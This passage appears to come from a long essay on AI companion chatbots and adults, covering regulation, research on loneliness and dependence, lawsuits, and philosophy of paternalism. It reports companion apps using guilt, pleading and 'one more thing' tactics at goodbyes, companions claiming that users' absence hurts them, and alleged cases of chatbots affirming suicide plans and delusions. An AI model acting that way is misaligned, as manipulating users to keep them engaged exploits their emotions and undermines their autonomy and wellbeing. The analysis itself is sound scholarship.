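In the EU, the relevant duties come from general rules in the AI Act. Since 2 February 2025, two bans in Article 5 have protected adults and children alike. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies where the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where this materially distorts behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

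These bans restrain sellers but do not prohibit an ordinary affectionate companion chatbot. A chatbot designed to frighten a lonely man into spending his savings by threatening to "die" might well violate the first ban. One that begs him to stay another ten minutes probably would not, because the harm is too small. The second ban is a poor fit for grief, because bereavement is neither an age nor a disability, and a court would have to stretch "social situation" to include it.

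Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the disclosure duty in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that people are told they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The article does not require repeated reminders. A man who has chatted with ChatGPT for months does not need such a notice and would be unlikely to get one.

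### The free-speech objection

The US First Amendment restrains only governments, so OpenAI may end a conversation that a state might not be able to order it to end. Opponents of laws on companion chatbots can argue that a chatbot's replies are its developer's speech, or at least words that an adult has a right to receive. The second argument rests on the listener's rights and does not require software to have any. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it held that the First Amendment protects video games even though they are interactive, and struck down California's ban on selling violent ones to minors. An adult's wish to hear kind words from a machine seems at least as worthy of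 protection. If a court agreed, a law that singled out emotional conversation would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

Mandatory notices are easier to defend because, since *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, courts have applied a lenient test to rules that make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. "You are not talking to a human" is that kind of information, although a court would have to extend the rule from advertisements to conversations. A mandatory message telling the widower that he was becoming too attached would be an opinion about his life, and much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

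Courts have said little about chatbot output, and the best-known ruling concerns a child. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The ruling gives little support to a statute that restricts adults, because it was preliminary and came in a private lawsuit over a child's death.

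It does, however, supply the main reply to the objection: companion laws regulate product design. This reply is convincing for timers, exit buttons and reward schedules, which work the same way whatever the companion talks about. It is less convincing for rules about warmth or flattery, because a chatbot's personality consists almost entirely of what it says. China's ban on excessive pandering would probably fail in an American court, if only because it is vague. A narrow ban on deceiving customers into staying would have a better chance, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

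### How far beyond informing?

The table sorts the main duties owed to adults.

| | China | New York | California (SB 243) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | AI label; alert on signs of dependence; warnings for older users | Notice at the start; crisis referral | Notice if users would be misled; crisis referral | Notice unless AI is obvious |
| Interrupts | Reminder after every two hours; intervention in a crisis | Notice every three hours | None | None |
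| Limits | Registration with an emergency contact | No companion without a crisis protocol | No suicide or self-harm content; no companion without a protocol | None |
| Bans | Inducing dependence; manipulation; obstructing exit; pornography | None | None | Manipulation and exploitation that cause significant harm |

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛 2026), a comparison based on China's draft, attributes the difference to two views of the user. It argues that American law lets individuals decide what the relationship is like and intervenes only in extremes such as suicide, while Chinese law treats the user as vulnerable and requires social values to be built into the product. The contrast is fair, but it is weaker under China's final measures. They dropped the ban on simulated relatives for the elderly, and they let an informed adult keep a virtual partner and talk to it all night, with a reminder every two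 hours. None of these laws would require the widower's thirty-minute cut-off.

Chinese law goes beyond requiring companies to inform adults, chiefly by requiring them to involve a third person in a crisis and by holding them responsible for users' attachment itself. EU law goes further than informing adults only where manipulation causes serious harm. New York and California do so mainly where suicide is at issue, and they give adults little specific protection against AI companions designed to keep them talking. The Chinese bans are also the vaguest, and a company that could lose its whole service over the meaning of "dependence" has good reason to restrict adults more than the text requires.

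## What is known about harm and benefit to adults?

Many of the limits companies and governments place on chatbots assume that long or intimate use can harm adults. Researchers have tested this with experiments and observational studies. In experiments, they assign people to chatbots at random, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot. In observational studies, they follow people who chose to use a chatbot and who may already have differed from those who didn't. The main experiments have lasted a month or less, and only observational studies cover a year.

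### Relief after a conversation

Talking to a chatbot makes people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to spend 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot, talking to another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 34 to 27 among the 54 people who knowingly talked to a chatbot, about as much as among the 46 who talked to a person. YouTube made no clear difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The groups were small, partly because half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check, but the results were similar when those people were included.

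In a second, week-long experiment, 314 people completed a 15-minute chat every day, while a comparison group of 362 people only reported how lonely they felt. A chat reduced loneliness by about six points on average. The drop was largest on the first day but still clear on the seventh. Over the week as a whole, people were less lonely after chatting than the comparison group, but the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

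Loneliness also fell gradually in the group that had no chatbot, perhaps because the daily questions felt like someone checking on them. So the chats brought relief each day, but the experiment does not show that people became less lonely between chats. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the relief depended more on feeling heard than on how well the chatbot handled the conversation.

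### A month of daily use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

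Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. The link was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 against 0.03 for loneliness. But participants decided how long to talk, so someone going through a bad month might have talked longer and also ended up lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so a slight overall fall in loneliness may have been due to the time of year.

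The randomised comparisons were less alarming. For the same amount of use, people who used a voice chatbot ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could choose freely, but less emotionally dependent. Both advantages faded among heavier users. These results give little support to rules that single out personal conversation, such as the widower's cut-off.

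The trial's results also come from very light use. The average participant spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28. The widower talks for an hour or two, so his cut-off would begin above every participant's daily average.

### Liking and wanting

A person can keep wanting something after it has stopped giving much pleasure. Psychologists see this gap between wanting and liking as one way dependence develops. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for it in a census-representative sample of 2,028 British adults. They adjusted the internal workings of an open-weight model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every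 weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about British politics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Over the month, participants grew sadder when their conversations ended. Those with a relationship-seeking version were about 6 points sadder on average than those with a relationship-avoiding one, and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending.

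Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by how their answers changed. Enjoyment and sadness at parting rose together for 45%, while for 23% sadness rose and enjoyment fell, a pattern the researchers call a sign that dependency is forming. Compared with a relationship-avoiding chatbot, a relationship-seeking one led to one extra case of this second pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also personal. Most of the 23% would therefore probably have shown the pattern with a relationship-avoiding chatbot too. "Dependency" is also a strong word, because someone could fit the pattern without the chatbot interfering with their life.

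Researchers found that a month of using relationship-seeking AI had no measurable effect on emotional health (an estimated 0 ± 0.05 standard deviations) and no clear effect on social health. People felt a little better straight after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The personal-matters group did no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once, which suggests that they missed a benefit rather than suffered a harm, although this comparison was not randomised.

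The moderately warm versions caused more attachment than the very warm one, so a company that tries to limit attachment by making a chatbot less warm could increase it instead. Typical commercial models released in 2025 came close to that moderate level. The coldest version had a different drawback. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to it, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

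The trial is the best evidence so far on how a chatbot's manner affects ordinary adults. But the participants followed a schedule, and two-thirds had not used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. An average close to zero could also hide a few people who did much better or much worse.

### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot helps depends partly on what the person would do otherwise. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another new student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than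 Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among those students.

New students are surrounded by other people looking for friends, and the researchers supplied the texting partner. A 60-year-old widower may have no one like that to text. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, compares chatbots to chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but no substitute for better food. In another of her studies, people who used AI to rehearse a difficult conversation were more likely to then have it with the person concerned. This gives some support to people who say they use a chatbot to practise.

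A smaller 21-day trial with 183 people compared a companion chatbot with word games. The companion had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, its result is a reason to compare companions with other pastimes before calling them addictive.

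### A year of ordinary use

Researchers can hardly make people use an AI companion for a year, so in longer studies they have to observe what people choose to do. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Emotional isolation predicted more use of chatbots for company, and more use predicted greater isolation four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

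Because the surveys came months apart, Folk and Dunn could see which change came first. This is better than a single survey, but it does not rule out other causes. A divorce, for example, might lead someone to use a chatbot within days and leave them more isolated months later. The finding on isolation also relies on a single self-report question.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no direct link with their later wellbeing. The researchers found only a tiny indirect link, because intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and people who were using chatbots intensively at the end had lower wellbeing. Through this indirect link, someone one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start would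 be about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing a year later.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the link mainly to people spending less time with others in person. But they measured that time, current chatbot use and final wellbeing in the same survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. Another problem is that 63% of participants did not return, and those who did had started with lower wellbeing and used chatbots less intensively. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured, but could not correct for any others.

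An earlier Stanford study of the same app covered 1,131 American users and nearly 465,000 of their messages, according to ICT Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that wellbeing was lower among people who had few social ties and went to the chatbot for emotional support. This helps identify a group that may need attention, but a correlation in survey answers cannot show that the chatbot lowered anyone's wellbeing.

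*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Finnish-led study, used Reddit posts instead of surveys. The researchers found people who wrote about "my Replika" and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The analysis covered nearly 2,000 users, according to Aalto University. The researchers matched the Replika users with people who had written in similar ways beforehand but who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. After joining the forums, Replika users wrote more about grief and other people, and also used more language that suggested loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The team also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, who reported comfort and growing social confidence as well as over-reliance and withdrawal.

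The matching makes this stronger evidence than a simple comparison of users with non-users, but it still has several weaknesses. Software estimated people's state of mind from what they wrote. A person's first forum post may not mark the start of their relationship with Replika, and people may join a forum because their life is getting worse. The posts used to identify users begin in January 2023, a month before Luka removed erotic role-play from the app, so some of the distress may have come from losing a companion rather than from having one.

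These studies include few people of the widower's age. Fortune (2026) mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. That is encouraging, but people often join such schemes at a low point and might have improved anyway. The widower is also an unusually heavy user. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive?* reports that, in a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, only 15% logged on every day and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour.

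### Does heavy use cause loneliness?

AI companionship is also linked to loneliness among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship. The sample mixes minors with young adults, and Gallup asked about use and loneliness at the same time.

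Such a link does not settle the cause. Suppose a researcher surveys the widower and his married neighbour, who uses a chatbot only for recipes. The widower spends 90 minutes a night with his chatbot and is much lonelier than his neighbour. However, he became lonely when his wife died, and he turned to the chatbot because he was lonely. Without it he might feel better, worse or the same, and comparing him with his neighbour cannot show which.

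Asking him again a year later would not necessarily help, since grief can deepen or ease for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) raises the same two problems about earlier research: troubled people may be more likely to choose these apps, and something else may cause both the trouble and the use. It would be most useful to compare him with similar widowers who had no chatbot, ideally because a researcher had randomly assigned who got one.

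This evidence does not rule out harm from chatbots. Folk and Dunn's results suggest that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, which may then make them lonelier.

### How many users show signs of trouble?

In an October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious trouble. It defined each problem and estimated how often real conversations matched the definition. It reported the results as percentages of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had put the number of weekly users at 800 million, and the last column multiplies each percentage by that figure.

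| Signs in a week's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding these numbers together could count some people more than once, because one person can show more than one sign. OpenAI also warned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method can alter the results considerably. A system that correctly cleared 99.9% of users with no sign of psychosis or mania would still wrongly flag about 800,000 people, more than the estimated number who show such signs. It could also miss people in trouble, since many never mention it to a chatbot.

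The figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. About 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who are suicidal. But the figures do show that even rare failures matter, because if ChatGPT had handled only 1% of the suicidal conversations badly, that would have affected about 12,000 people in a week.

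The attachment figure is well below the 4% of American adults who told Pew they used chatbots for companionship. The populations differ and OpenAI counted only one week, but the gap suggests that most people who use a chatbot for company do not show the kind of attachment that worries OpenAI. All three estimates describe autumn 2025. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, which was popular for companionship, so the rates may have changed.

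### Lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, six of them about adults. The families of Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48, allege that ChatGPT contributed to their suicides. Shamblin's parents say ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his distance from his family and affirmed his suicide plan over several hours on the night he died. Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Brooks says he had no history of mental illness before ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a great mathematical discovery.

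In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoid delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, sued Google over his son's suicide, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had drawn his son into a delusional romance.

These accounts come from one side's lawyers, who wrote them to win. OpenAI called the situation in the November suits heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. A settlement would not prove the claims either. The parties in *Garcia*, the case over a 14-year-old's death, agreed to settle before any trial on whether the chatbot had caused the death.

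Transcripts from the cases can still show what a chatbot wrote to someone who had said he was about to kill himself, and a company's internal documents can show what its staff knew. One well-documented case is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but proving that the person would otherwise have lived is much harder.

Lawsuits are almost no help in estimating how often chatbots harm users, because they leave out both the people who came to no harm and those whose families never sued. Some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT prevented a tenth of those deaths, nearly 65,000 would remain, and some of those people would have talked to it beforehand.

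People who think a chatbot saved them have no reason to sue, so lawsuits don't capture their experiences. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These accounts should be treated like the lawsuits. They show that a benefit is plausible, but not how often it happens or whether something else would have helped.

### How far the evidence goes

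It is well supported that people feel short-lived relief after a conversation with a chatbot, and that a moderately warm chatbot creates more attachment than a cold one. There is also good evidence that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day for a month has little effect, good or bad, on the average adult's wellbeing. It is well established that heavy users tend to be lonelier, but not that chatbot use causes their loneliness.

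The evidence that chatbots make people more isolated over a year is weaker. Folk and Dunn found this on one measure but not on another, and Zhang and colleagues found only a very small link. Still, the results of the year-long studies mostly point toward more isolation, and it would be fair to tell users that. Chatbots have plausibly also worsened some people's delusions or suicidal thoughts, but the public evidence is largely individual cases.

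Nobody knows how spending an hour or two with a chatbot every evening affects a widower over several years, or whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to. None of these studies tested a time limit, a reminder or a referral to other people. Even proof that heavy use is harmful would not show that cutting the widower off after thirty minutes would help him.

People who are already suicidal, manic or losing touch with reality are probably most at risk of the gravest harm from a wrong reply. A company that looked only for a psychiatric history would miss people like Brooks, if his account is right. Slower harms are most likely among people with few social ties who go to a chatbot for emotional support. Fang and colleagues also found more emotional dependence among people who had used companion apps before and those who trusted the chatbot more, but they treat these results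 as ideas for further research.

The widower lives alone and confides in his chatbot, so he may well belong to the second group. However, people with few others to talk to also have the most to lose if a provider takes the chatbot away. His isolation is a reason to find out how he is doing, but it doesn't show whether the conversations are hurting him.

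## When is an adult's attachment to an AI not fully their own choice?

Even if the widower's evenings with the assistant turned out to be bad for him, a soft paternalist would stop them only if something were also wrong with the choice itself. Critics of AI companionship often suggest that something is wrong with such choices, because the software has deceived users, manipulated their feelings, got them addicted or reached them when they were vulnerable. If the critics are right, some limits on adults are soft paternalism and much easier to defend.

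### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Someone who sprinkles arsenic on his eggs believing it is salt has not chosen to eat arsenic. Someone who knows every relevant fact and is calm, sober and under no pressure is at the other extreme. Most choices fall somewhere between. Even fatigue or a headache would make a choice less than perfectly voluntary, and Feinberg rejects perfect voluntariness as a standard because hardly anyone ever meets it. The widower, tired and grieving at ten at night, would not meet it.

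The more harm a choice risks, the more voluntary it must be, so choosing to talk for another half-hour requires very little voluntariness. If a lonely man wants to spend his savings on keeping a companion "alive", or writes that he means to die tonight, other people have good reason to check that he knows what he is doing. But a foolish choice can still be voluntary. *Harm to Self* defends gamblers and adventurers who prefer excitement to a long life, because their recklessness expresses their own values.

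Even when a choice is not fully voluntary, others may interfere only within limits. Mill lets a bystander seize a traveller about to cross an unsafe bridge because "he does not desire to fall into the river", but only until the traveller understands the danger. Feinberg adds that the choice must be dangerous to justify interference. A drunk's decision to walk home may be no more voluntary than a decision to cross the bridge, but nobody should stop him if the road is safe.

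The example supports fewer limits on chatbots than it may seem to. The bystander grabs the man because there is no time to warn him, but a company can nearly always show a warning on the screen. The bystander also may not keep holding the man back once he has shown that he knows about the rotten planks, and the widower's cut-off is like doing that every evening.

### False belief

Feinberg imagines a Mr Roe who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe insists the drug is harmless, he isn't choosing the harm, and the state may protect him from his mistake. If he knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it, the state should usually leave him alone. Someone who loves a chatbot could be in either position. They might think a person is typing the replies, or they might know how the software works and like the conversations anyway.

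Arneson points out that a desire can depend entirely on a false belief, so that correcting the belief would end the desire. This suggests telling the user the truth and seeing whether they carry on, a test the widower already passes.

A label saying "this is AI" will not correct every belief that matters. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who knew that the companion was a program but still worried about what would happen to it if the user could no longer log in. Other users felt guilty about deleting an account or leaving it idle, and some companions reportedly said this hurt them. Philosophers disagree about whether software could have feelings, so a government should not rule on the question, but it can still forbid companies from presenting invented suffering as fact to keep customers.

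The widower's most likely mistake is to assume that the assistant will always be there. The company could retire his favourite model next month, and it would be worth telling him that before he becomes attached.

When someone holds a false belief, it is justified to inform them and, if the mistake is dangerous, to delay them long enough to take the information in. Feinberg would go further with smokers and have the state constantly remind them of the medical facts. Researchers have no comparable facts to give chatbot users, so a warning that evening conversations damage health would replace one unsupported belief with another.

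### Manipulation at the moment of leaving

The best evidence of manipulation concerns goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in about 12% of conversations in two datasets and 23% in a third. The rate passed half in some of the longest conversations. When a user says goodbye, the company learns that a customer is about to leave and has a chance to respond.

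The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. On each app, a language model played the user 200 times. Each time, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation. The rate was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.AI, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The researchers found no such replies on the sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish.

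To test whether the tactics work, they asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended in one of these ways and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

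| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
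| Promises "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

Chatbots that promised one more thing kept people talking about six times as long as those that said a polite farewell. People stayed out of curiosity, while the pushier replies made some people write back angrily. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite about it, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. In another experiment, the promise worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

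Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they generally gain when people stay longer. Flourish, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose as well as a profit motive), sold no premium extras at the time. Customers may abandon an app that begs or threatens, but the most effective tactic did not make people more inclined to quit, so competition is unlikely to eliminate it. The study does not show that the companies planned these tactics. The replies could have come from developers' instructions, from training models to hold attention or from an accident of training. But lack of intent is a weaker excuse once a company knows about the replies and leaves them in.

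In the experiments, paid participants who were new to the chatbot stayed an extra minute or so in a single session. A needy farewell might affect a person in love more strongly, and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion. Even so, delaying a goodbye by a minute and a half does not explain a year of devotion. The results justify action against the tactic, but they do not show that the user's attachment is involuntary.

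Banning these replies would restrict the seller. The user has just said what they want to do, and a ban would help them do it, so justifying the ban doesn't require a view about how they should spend the evening.

However, a rule addressed to sellers can still be paternalistic if it takes away something that informed customers want, as a ban on making cigarettes does. Few people want software to make them feel guilty for leaving, but some adults enjoy melodrama and might ask for a character, such as a jealous vampire, who tries to stop them from leaving. A flat ban on such replies would be paternalistic towards these adults. A better rule would forbid the replies unless the user has asked for them and, as China's measures already do, require an exit that always works. With those two conditions, the rule would not be paternalistic towards the user.

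### Compulsion

Compulsion is hard to identify from the outside. Long hours with an AI do not prove it, and neither does wanting something more than one likes it, which is common in ordinary habits. *Harm to Self* also distinguishes compulsion from weakness of will. A smoker who lights another cigarette while thinking it stupid may still be acting voluntarily. Forcing him to stop would infringe his autonomy, but he may ask others in advance to restrain him, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast.

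Companies can make such self-restraint harder. Knox and colleagues list possible causes of harm, including designing a product to serve only users' immediate desires, which is like handing a cigarette to someone trying to quit.

A better sign of trouble is a failed attempt to stop. Suppose the widower resolves every Sunday to be in bed by eleven, but is still typing at two in the morning. The company should offer him an easy-to-find limit that he can't lift until the next day. It has no similar reason to impose the limit on someone who has never wanted to stop. If a user has stopped eating or lost a job and still can't quit, other people may need to do more. A clinician who can examine the person can judge that better than software that counts hours.

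### Crisis and cognitive disability

Mill makes an exception for people who are delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly. Feinberg would likewise presume that a wish to die is not voluntary until somebody shows otherwise. If a man is about to chop off his own hand, Feinberg would let anyone stop him and then have a tribunal determine whether the man is calm and competent. The tribunal would decide whether the choice was really his, not whether it was wise. A chatbot company has no tribunal and can't establish competence from a transcript, so its intervention in a crisis should be brief and bring in a person who can establish it.

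Grief alone is not a crisis that makes an adult's choices involuntary. It can last for years, and if it made every choice involuntary, a widower could not validly agree to sell his house during that time. Grief might justify a pause before he sends his savings to an AI companion company, but it would hardly justify one before he tells an assistant about his day.

Cognitive impairment is often permanent, so other people cannot wait for it to pass. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people aged 60 or over with mild, moderate or severe impairment used AI. They interviewed 31 of them and asked doctors or relatives about the other 14. Twelve had used chatbots designed for emotional companionship. Some of the systems ended long conversations or told users to do something else. One doctor welcomed this "push-away action" for fear that AI would weaken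 already fragile relationships, though the interviews could not show whether AI had that effect.

Many people with mild impairment resented the protection. One man, whose system told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself, said that he was an adult and should have his own dignity. A woman said that some features had themselves become barriers, including limits on chatting time. People with severe impairment showed far less resentment, but Meng and colleagues warn that this does not prove consent. Some may have lowered their expectations or relied on carers to deal with the system, and others may no longer have been able to object. Complaint counts would therefore make a strict design look best among the people least able to complain.

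A diagnosis is therefore a poor basis for a limit. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, instead presumes that an adult has capacity, treats capacity as specific to each decision, and does not let anyone infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice. If the widower developed mild dementia, he might still be the best judge of whether he enjoyed an evening's conversation. But if the assistant had been speaking as his late wife and he began to lay the table for her, he would no longer understand what he was choosing. Refusing to play the role would then be soft paternalism.

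### Whose desire is it?

An informed, calm and competent person can still have an attachment that somebody else cultivated. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire one's own.

Harry Frankfurt's influential 1971 test is whether a person wants to have the desires that move him. An addict who takes a drug because he craves it, but wishes he did not crave it, fails. Gerald Dworkin also ties autonomy to the ability to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them, but he adds that deception or manipulation must not have corrupted that reflection. A widower who looks forward to his evenings with an AI assistant, and is glad that he does, easily passes Frankfurt's test. He also passes Dworkin's, unless the assistant has used deception or manipulation to shape his opinion of it.

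Frankfurt's test has a serious weakness, because a skilful enough product could create both the attachment and the user's approval of it. Anthropic faces a version of this problem when it judges reliance on Claude by what the user would endorse on reflection, because some users will do that reflecting with Claude.

John Christman therefore looks at how the desire arose. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he argues that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it, and if they were able to reflect on it clearly. The widower would probably accept that his attachment grew out of bereavement. But suppose he learned that the company had tried several versions of the assistant on lonely people and kept the one they found hardest to leave. He might not mind, but he might also feel exploited, in which case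 his attachment would fail Christman's test even though he had been content with it before.

*Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, pays more attention to the people and institutions around the chooser. Its contributors differ, but they broadly agree that people develop and keep the ability to run their own lives through relationships, and that oppressive relationships can damage it. On this approach, it matters whether anyone else would listen to the widower and whom he would ask if he began to have doubts, because if he has only the assistant, he would have to ask it about itself.

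Suppose he is content and doesn't mind how the company designed the assistant, but nobody else talks to him any more. His attachment passes both Frankfurt's and Christman's tests. A relational theorist might still doubt that he is fully autonomous, because he had such poor options to choose from. That doubt supports funding a bereavement group and giving him a lift to it. It doesn't support the cut-off, which would take away one relationship without providing another.

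The tests can also give different results when someone is ashamed of the attachment. If the widower enjoyed the conversations but wished he didn't, the attachment would not be his own by Frankfurt's test. A relational theorist would ask where the shame came from. If his neighbours had jeered at him for talking to a machine, the wish to stop might be less his own than the attachment.

### Can any attachment be called a defect?

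A critic can find a defect in almost any attachment. Newlyweds believe false things about each other, suitors flatter, parents use guilt, and people in love can't think about anything else. If all this made choices involuntary, soft paternalism could justify forbidding many ordinary marriages. In 1971, Feinberg measured voluntariness against Aristotle's idea of deliberate choice. He dropped this standard in *Harm to Self* because so few acts would meet it that soft paternalism would hardly differ in practice from hard paternalism.

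Arneson thinks soft paternalists make "a fetish of voluntary choice", even if they lower the standard for it. A person can have a great life through luck without ever choosing carefully, and choosing carefully does not prevent one disaster after another. Arneson doubts that a small difference in voluntariness, just above or below the standard, could decide whether other people may step in.

A soft paternalist can reply by setting three conditions for claiming that a user's choice is defective. There should be evidence of the defect apart from the attachment itself, such as a lie that the user believed, a scripted plea or a failed attempt to stop. The defect must also explain the choice, since someone who would continue without it doesn't need protection. Finally, the defect should count equally in human and AI relationships. Grief at the start of a friendship is not a reason to end it, so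 grief alone should not be a reason to end an attachment to an AI.

Feinberg counts strange behaviour as evidence that a choice is not fully voluntary only if the behaviour is also plainly self-damaging, and the person may rebut that presumption. The widower's evening conversations with a chatbot are unusual at his age, which may seem to support the critic, but the research on chatbots comes nowhere near showing that such conversations are plainly self-damaging.

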